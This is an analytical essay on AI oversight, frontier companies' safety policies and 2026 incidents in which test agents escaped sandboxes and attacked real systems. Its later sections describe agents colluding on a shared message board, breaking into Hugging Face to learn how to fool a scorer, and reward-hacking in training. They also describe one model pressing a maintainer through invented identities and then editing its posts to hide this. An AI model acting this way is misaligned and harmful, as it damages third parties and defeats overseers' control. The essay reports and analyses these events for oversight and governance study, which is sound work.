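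The specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If the software missed a clot and the radiologist missed it too, perhaps because the software had raised no alarm, the scan counted as an agreement. The study can therefore show that the radiologists' corrections were good, but not how many corrections they failed to make. Even the figure of 88.7% is less firm than it looks. When the team presented the study in 2024, it put the radiologists' success rate at 77%, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*

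Corrections went much less well in a study of 1,052 X-rays that AuntMinnieEurope describes. Radiographers, the staff who take the images, overrode 33% of the AI's wrong results and 18% of its right ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But because the AI was seldom wrong, they overrode 176 right results and only 28 wrong ones.

A short formula explains how a checker with some skill can still do harm. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right answers that the overseer wrongly changes. The overseer reduces the number of errors only if

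e × c > (1 − e) × f

For the radiographers, e was about 0.08, so the left side is about 0.027 and the right side about 0.17. If every override of a right result introduced an error, they made the results considerably worse, though some of those overrides may have changed only a detail. The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the overseer catches half of its errors, f has to stay below about 0.5%. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and a hospital might accept several false alarms to catch one clot.

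### What an overseer needs

Independent information probably explains much of the Northwell radiologists' success. They had the whole scan and were trained to read it without help. A Detroit detective with a facial-recognition match and no other evidence had much less to check it against. Employers can increase independence by having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which has improved decisions in some experiments Green cites. But this takes longer, which removes much of the saving that led the employer to buy the system.

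The time a reviewer has is easier to calculate. Someone who has to review 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, without a break. That isn't enough to investigate anything, and an employer who sets such a workload has decided in advance to let most of the alerts through. For the failures that Bainbridge thought too fast for any operator, an automatic brake is a better safeguard than a person.

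Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the authority to reverse a decision or halt the system, but they also have to be willing to use it. Sailors on American aircraft carriers readily stopped flight operations because nobody punished them for being mistaken. If managers treat every override as a delay that the reviewer must justify, reviewers will soon learn to approve the system's decisions.

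The overseer and the employer also need to know how often the AI is wrong and how often the overseer notices. Counting how often the overseer disagrees with the AI does not show how many errors the overseer misses. Airports measure how well screeners detect weapons by inserting fictitious images of them into scans of real luggage and recording how many the screeners find. A deployer could similarly plant known errors in an AI system's output, often enough to keep reviewers alert, and remove any the reviewers missed before those errors did harm. Article 14 does not require such a test, but the standards due before December 2027 could.

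## Company safety policies and the people who apply them, 2023 to mid-2026

The AI Act's rules on overseers apply to systems already in use, but whether a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) trains or releases a powerful model depends largely on a safety policy it wrote for itself. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The policies began as voluntary promises, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them.

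### From a threshold to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, starts from four abilities that would make a model dangerous. The model could help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. It could sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily, or it could automate research, including research on AI itself. Each ability has a threshold, and the procedure runs like this:

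1. Every three to six months, staff test the models and draft a Risk Report. It covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, and usually some outside experts do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead.
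4. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if it leans heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two levels of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so a model that has one needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" capability could open new routes, so the model also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. In September 2026, OpenAI designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time.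 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

At both companies, the people who can overrule the safety specialists are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, is one of the company's founders. That gives him more standing than most employees to argue with the chief executive, but presumably also a larger stake in the company's success.

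A policy also needs staff to carry it out. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By then the company was rewriting its safety framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### How Anthropic applied its research threshold

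The procedure needs a lot of judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers normally achieve a ninefold gain each year from extra computing power and better algorithms combined, they would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. To judge whether this has happened, staff must compare the current pace with the fastest one sustained before AI contributed much, and with the pace they would otherwise have expected. They must then decide how much of any difference is due to AI rather than to more staff or more computers.

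In February 2026 the policy still had a lower threshold, for automating the work of junior researchers. Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April it specified that progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it also excluded the case where AI tools only kept progress from slowing.

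On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a document saying that its newest model probably had not met the threshold. The next day, the company stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the statement in the filing on the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current ones.

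Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. For instance, a steady pace is weak evidence that progress is about to accelerate. But the April and July changes both made the threshold harder to reach, and the company made them as it was getting close to it.

The company had changed its rules at convenient moments before. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the standard had to stop. It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from an employee stealing the model.

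### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic (2026) dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, announced on 24 February. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

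Its stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, they set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models and to influence the others.

A simple calculation shows how much riskier the other developers would have to become for this argument to hold. Suppose six developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 5.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 4.9%. To do no good, the pause would have to raise the risk from each of the other five to about 1.2%. That increase is small enough to make the argument plausible. But a pause could also make the others safer, by showing that stopping is possible or by alarming governments into acting, and nobody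 has measured either effect.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards and that Anthropic's are worse. Both depend on knowing what competitors are doing in private, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't know. The old pledge required evidence of safety before the company could go ahead, whereas these duties require it to stop only if it has evidence about its competitors. *Challenger*'s engineers faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof.

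Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode put the new policy on a list of decisions that made him ask what Anthropic really stands for. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which includes both lists. When the policy changed, Chris Painter of METR warned in comments to *TIME* that danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm if there was no fixed line. GovAI on balance preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic used its new freedom and how others reacted.

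In November 2026 Anthropic used that freedom to slow down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 extra people to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has therefore still paused since the pledge ended, but if it had decided to carry on, outsiders would no longer have had a rule to accuse it of breaking.

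### A flattering chatbot, an unauthorised edit and two leaks

The policies cover catastrophic risks, so they leave out most of what can go wrong in an AI company's day-to-day work. Five failures in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with the policies' thresholds, but they show how AI companies handle warnings and routine work.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to the account OpenAI published a week later, the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. Its managers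 weighed the good results against the testers' vague misgiving and released the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and later called the decision to release it wrong.

OpenAI then promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when quantitative results look good. That corrects its mistake, but testers' hunches can also be wrong, and a company that acted on all of them might release nothing. Recording each concern and later checking whether it was justified would help managers judge how much weight to give the next one.

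In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions. It promised to prevent unreviewed changes, publish the instructions and have staff monitor the chatbot day and night. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, not an unauthorised edit. Blocking unreviewed changes is a good safeguard against the first failure, but a reviewer can still approve a change without foreseeing its effects.

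Anthropic exposed internal material by mistake twice in March 2026. *Fortune* reported on 26 March that the company had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Its website system made uploaded files public unless someone changed the setting. Five days later, Anthropic released an update of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. The company blamed human error both times. The leaks did not expose the models themselves, and Anthropic said they exposed no customer data.

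Both leaks have simple technical remedies. A website can keep files private until someone publishes them, and a program can block the release of a package that contains the wrong kind of file. Like the pins on a gas cylinder, these safeguards would work even when the employee is tired or in a hurry. But OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to trust their testers, and no comparable safeguard could have replaced their judgment.

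### Are AI companies drifting towards disaster?

Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company can complete every one of its safety procedures and still drift towards a catastrophe, as NASA did before *Challenger*. They take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and look for each of them in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** Companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. An evaluation that might delay a release, or a finding that might block one, becomes an obstacle, and the people urging caution have to prove their case.
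- **False assurance from past success.** A model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows, so the company trusts both the model and the tests. Each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and different incentives. Critical findings may be on file without anyone having the authority to act on them.
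- **Weakened independent oversight.** Companies write, apply and enforce their own policies, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX. The expertise to check them also accumulates inside the companies.

They think AI companies are worse placed than NASA or Boeing because all four mechanisms operate at the same time in organisations little more than ten years old.

The GPT-4o release partly fits the account. Good test results gave false assurance, and the testers had only a feeling to set against them. But secrecy played little part, because managers knew about the testers' misgivings and overruled them. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the launch's management chain, which could have helped here.

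The evidence that these mechanisms predict disaster is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, which happens only after a disaster. Whether the four mechanisms are a warning also depends on how common they are in organisations that never have a disaster. If every organisation that failed had all four, and so did 90% of those that did not fail, finding all four would raise the odds of a disaster by only about 11%. The mechanisms may well be that common. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, which became much safer over the same decades.

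They concede that their evidence is equally consistent with companies that are learning, and suggest a test. A company that is learning should change its policy when new safety information arrives, while one that is drifting should loosen its policy in response to competition. Anthropic's published list of changes gives a mixed result. Anthropic justified dropping the pledge by pointing to competitors, which counts as drift on this test. But in April 2026 it made the policy stricter by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group guaranteed to see an unredacted Risk Report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, but also began to require that the public version disclose every redaction.

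### What a refinery would ask

Reliability engineers, who manage the risk of equipment failure, would want to know how much danger remains once all safeguards are in place. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published in December 2025, was written by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. It explains that engineers sort risks by how likely and how harmful they are. A well-run American refinery will accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one hazard kills someone. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million.

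For AI, he uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction depending on how the question was worded. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because the survey covers the whole field over an unlimited time and ignores the benefits. The survey also reports opinions, whereas risk estimates for a refinery can draw on decades of failure records. But if the experts had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be about 17 times Compton's limit. He knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk it was leaving in place.

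Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument into separate claims, for example that severe hidden faults in a model's goals are "very unlikely", and sets out how the assessment could be wrong. Readers can dispute each claim, but cannot easily compare "very unlikely" with NASA's figure of 1 in 270. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may catch errors in the reasoning, but it is a poor independent check on its own trustworthiness.

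The MIRI essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until he needs it. Developers test whether a model will deceive them when it has a reason to. If they train it to pass those tests, they may get an honest model, or one that is better at hiding its deception. The second result would turn an evident failure into a hidden one and defeat any safety policy that depends on tests to show when a model has crossed a threshold.

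Some people in AI safety have therefore asked whether AI companies could become high-reliability organisations like the aircraft carriers. Research is a bad fit, because a mistaken judgement about a new model may not show for months, if at all. Staff may also treat practices copied from a flight deck as a ritual and learn to skip them. But much of the work at an AI company is repetitive. Employees publish files, package software, change a chatbot's instructions and set up test environments, and they usually find out soon when something goes wrong. The Grok and Claude Code mistakes happened in this kind of work, where the carriers' practices are most likely to help.

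### What publication makes visible

The companies' best argument for written policies is that outsiders can compare what the companies promised with what they did. The public knows about Anthropic's late tests because Anthropic listed them in a review. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic also publishes safety goals with deadlines. In February 2026 it committed to building an internal system at least as good at bypassing its weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, though this was the company's own assessment.

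The dispute over the research threshold is stronger evidence, because METR disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR could do so only because the threshold was in writing and Anthropic had shared its internal data. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed some details. McCandlish acknowledged this in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up.

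A published procedure also makes it easier to check whether a company followed its rules than whether it decided well. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its safety policy, and the review is designed to cover procedure, not outcomes. OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o would probably have passed such a review, because the company had run its usual tests and its managers had heard the testers' doubts before wrongly deciding to release it.

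## The 2026 breaches during AI testing and what investigators blamed

Safety policies rely on tests to show what a model can do, but in July 2026 some of those tests caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which use software tools to work through many-step tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that had escaped their sandbox broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

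To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from assisting cyberattacks. That left the sandbox as the main safeguard.

### Four chances to stop

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the trouble began during training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent could not find a file it needed. It left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, although OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. By 26 May some agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

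People at OpenAI then had at least four chances to intervene. The events in this table come from the technical report, and the last column is inference made in hindsight.

| Date (2026) | What people saw and decided | What could have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. | A duty to tell the security leaders whenever a model exceeds its limits, so that they could pause the training |
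| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. | A rule that the test stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue |
| 5 July | The service had failed the night before. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, took it offline and revoked their credentials. The leaders responsible for the response did not grasp that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. | A handover of the 27 June finding, which would have shown the leaders that they had more than a software flaw to fix |
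| 7 July | With the service rebuilt, the hacking tests resumed. | A deliberate attempt to break out of the rebuilt sandbox before the restart, or live monitoring of the agents' reasoning |

The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders handling a related emergency did not. This institutional failure to share information weakened both the leaders' decision when they repaired the service on 5 July and the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. If the four chances to stop the agents had been independent, each with even odds of success, all four would have failed only about 6% of the time. But these two decisions were not independent, because the same missing information could have helped with both.

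The on-call staff may have had a reasonable excuse for letting the test run. A hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alert during one is weaker evidence of trouble than usual. OpenAI did not explain the staff's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains no reasoning from any employee. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the staff were in a hurry, reluctant to lose results, or sure that the sandbox would hold.

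The May warning was probably the most valuable of the four. The model that later led the attack was still in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet, so an early pause might have kept it from learning to use them. By 27 June, stopping one test would not have changed the model's habits.

After the restart, agents were back on the internet by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The investigation that connected the two events did not begin until 19 July, when an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network prompted it.

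OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on the missed warnings. It concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "should have".

OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run the software on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. An alert also might not have been enough, since the staff who received one on 27 June had let the test continue.

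### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

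In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Its creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. These targets were included unintentionally, because it is often hard to know in advance whether a flaw is usable.

OpenAI's own models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The faulty questions, a latent condition in the test, therefore contributed to the agents' behaviour.

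The agents found a shortcut to the right answers within four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings for Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

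METR found that the agents that joined the attack recognised it was outside their task, and that they joined partly because they were generally inclined to help other agents. OpenAI quotes one agent that considered the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted permission it had no authority to give.

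Training had made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found cases in which a model was rewarded for cheating on a training task, for example by copying the program it was supposed to recreate. The rate of this kind of probing rose during one of the training runs that produced the main model. The people who chose those rewards did not know at the time that they were rewarding cheating.

Three independent researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment and stated that, except in a few places they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But their scope excluded the safeguards and OpenAI's own response, both of which the US National Transportation Safety Board would have made central to its inquiry. The report is therefore not enough to determine how much blame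 belongs to the staff who let the tests continue.

There was also far too much material to read by hand, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In Swain and Guttmann's terms, there was high dependence between the reviewer and the agent it was checking.

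### The connection that Irregular left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. Those six runs affected three organisations.

All six involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an Israeli security company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open. In each case Claude was looking for a piece of secret data hidden somewhere on a fictional company's network:

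- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, but the invented company had the same name as a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it obtained access to several hundred rows from a database. It recognised in all four that the system was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a scanner at a security company, and Claude used the credentials it collected there to get further in. It had reasoned early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
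- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

OpenAI (2026) describes a test at Irregular in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg.

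In November 2026 Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He told a Bloomberg conference in London that the controls meant to isolate the tests "were not set up as they were intended", and that the models had not subverted them. He called the remedy very straightforward and said Irregular had applied it the same day.

Lahav has disclosed few technical details, so outsiders cannot check this account properly. But time pressure differs from a slip because it involves decisions. Somebody agreed to the deadlines, and somebody decided to begin without testing whether the connection was closed. Anthropic accepts that either company could have tested the connection, watched the tests as they ran or read the records more thoroughly. Irregular's configuration was therefore one of several latent conditions, and Anthropic was responsible for some of the others.

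### Why the rate per run misleads

Six runs in 141,006 is 1 in 23,501, or about 0.004%, which looks reassuringly low. The figure combines two different chances:

breaches per run = (share of runs with an open connection) × (chance that a model attacks a real system when the connection is open)

Anthropic's July account does not give the number of runs that had an open connection. If 1 run in 100 had one, the models attacked a real system in about 1 in 235 of those runs. If only 24 runs had one, they did so in one out of four. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but a company should worry most about its configurations in the first case and at least as much about its model in the second.

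The 141,006 runs were also not independent trials, because many of them shared an environment, and someone who leaves a connection open exposes every run that uses it. The failures can be counted as six runs, three affected organisations or, as far as Anthropic's account shows, a single misunderstanding. The four Opus runs all followed from the same coincidence of names, so they are closer to one failure that occurred four times than to four separate failures.

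To estimate how often people make this mistake, a company should count the environments its staff set up. Suppose the 141,006 runs used 100 environments and staff had left one of them open. The error rate would be 1%, and a company that built 50 more environments at that rate would have about a 40% chance of leaving at least one open. Adding thousands of runs in the existing environments would lower the rate per run, but staff would be just as likely to leave a new environment open.

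The same reasoning applies across companies. Four developers disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular ran, but if those incidents all stem from one faulty set-up, they are not four independent pieces of evidence about AI models. An outside tester has the advantage of not sharing a developer's interest in a good result. But when competitors all hire the same tester, its mistakes become a common cause of failure for the whole industry.

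### The competing explanations

People who investigated or commented on the breaches disagree about the main cause. Each explanation fits some of the evidence well and leaves something out:

| Who | Main cause | What the explanation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Lahav, and some outside security experts Bloomberg cites | Wrongly configured controls | OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation, whereas at Irregular it was missing |
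| Anthropic | An operational failure more than a failure of the models | One model carried on after recognising that its target was real |
| OpenAI | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and weak escalation of warnings | Why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| METR and Redwood | The agents' wish to fool the scorer, which impossible tasks encouraged | The safeguards and OpenAI's response |

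"Misaligned" here means the models did things their developers did not want. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI saw the failure as one of alignment as much as security.

Anthropic has a good argument for its own case. Its models had false information about where they were and used an open path instead of breaking out, and realistic details are normal in such exercises. But under the same false instructions the research model stopped and Opus 4.7 did not, so the model's behaviour evidently mattered too. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but rightly adds that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish this.

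OpenAI spreads the blame more widely and supports part of its explanation with an experiment. When it repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that ordinary safeguards help, although OpenAI did the measuring, but it does not show that they would have prevented the breach. A hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others then used. However, METR thought that agents working alone probably could not have achieved some of what the group did.

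Companies also have an interest in how people explain a failure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, complained that each of the two accounts of the Hugging Face breach available at the time suited whoever gave it. A configuration error is quick to correct and does not imply a fault in the product. A developer that describes its models as dangerously capable may also be advertising them. These motives do not make an explanation false, but they are reasons to want investigators who can choose their own questions.

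California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave a harsher explanation when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that he argued the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without enough supervision. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* adds the claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

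These allegations are unproven. The warnings of 26 May and 27 June are good evidence for the state's case because they show that people inside OpenAI had seen agents exceed their limits. In OpenAI's favour, the agents got out through flaws that neither the company nor the software's supplier had known about. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident "a complete error" but rejected the state's description of it, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He also argued that some risks appear only when developers expose a system to real conditions. That is a reason to test models outside a laboratory, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

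### The British tests with the internet deliberately on

If misconfigured controls fully explained the breaches, models should stay within their task when nobody has misconfigured the isolation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally ran a partial test of this. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' filters to be switched off.

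In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

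No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox, and nobody had left a connection open by mistake, so this kind of behaviour can occur without faulty isolation. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) applied his term "genie behavior" to AISI's results. The term suits an agent that pursues the goal people gave it by means they would never have accepted.

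In some runs, AISI set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent believed the task had no solution within its limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI did not think its errors fully explained the result, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

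AISI's most important error was a misjudgement. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Checking the configuration would not have revealed the error, because AISI had chosen that configuration deliberately. This is also human error in the broad sense. But if the term covers every decision that turns out badly, it applies to any breach, whatever the model did, and does not help anyone decide whether to retrain a model or close a connection.

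Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. This difference is suggestive but weak evidence, partly because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

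Cutting off internet access would have prevented all of these actions, whatever their cause. But AISI and Lahav think the best way to measure some hacking abilities may be to give models controlled access to realistic online environments. If they are right, complete isolation makes tests of those abilities safer but less informative, and testers who allow online access must rely more on the model's own restraint and on people or software monitoring it.

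Alert people prevented the worst outcomes. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of another file opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

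### What the breaches mean for the three claims

The breaches fit the claim that people can reduce error but never eliminate it, as almost any accident would, but they also show that some errors were easy to prevent. The coincidence of names, for example, had a simple remedy. Internet standards reserve certain address endings, such as ".test", that no real website can use. Giving fictional companies those addresses would ensure that they didn't share a web address with a real company, though an agent might then guess that it was in a test.

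The cases also fit the claim that a technical fix moves error from operators to the people who design and manage the system. Nobody was operating the agents when they attacked. People made all the human mistakes earlier, when they configured a network, wrote a test or decided to continue one. No comparable record exists from before companies used sandboxes, so the cases cannot show whether total error rose or fell.

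The breaches suggest that mistakes made earlier, when a system is designed, have become more dangerous. OpenAI put its rebuilt service online on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way through it to the internet. Many agents were searching for weaknesses at once and sharing what they found. Designers can no longer assume they will have years to notice a small hole they left in a system.

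The evidence is weakest for the claim that the remaining error is too large for a technology whose worst failure would be irreversible. The harm was limited. According to SGGP, Hugging Face confirmed that the attackers had accessed five customer datasets but found its models, applications and software packages unaffected. None of the attacks caused an irreversible disaster, so they cannot show that one is possible, let alone likely.

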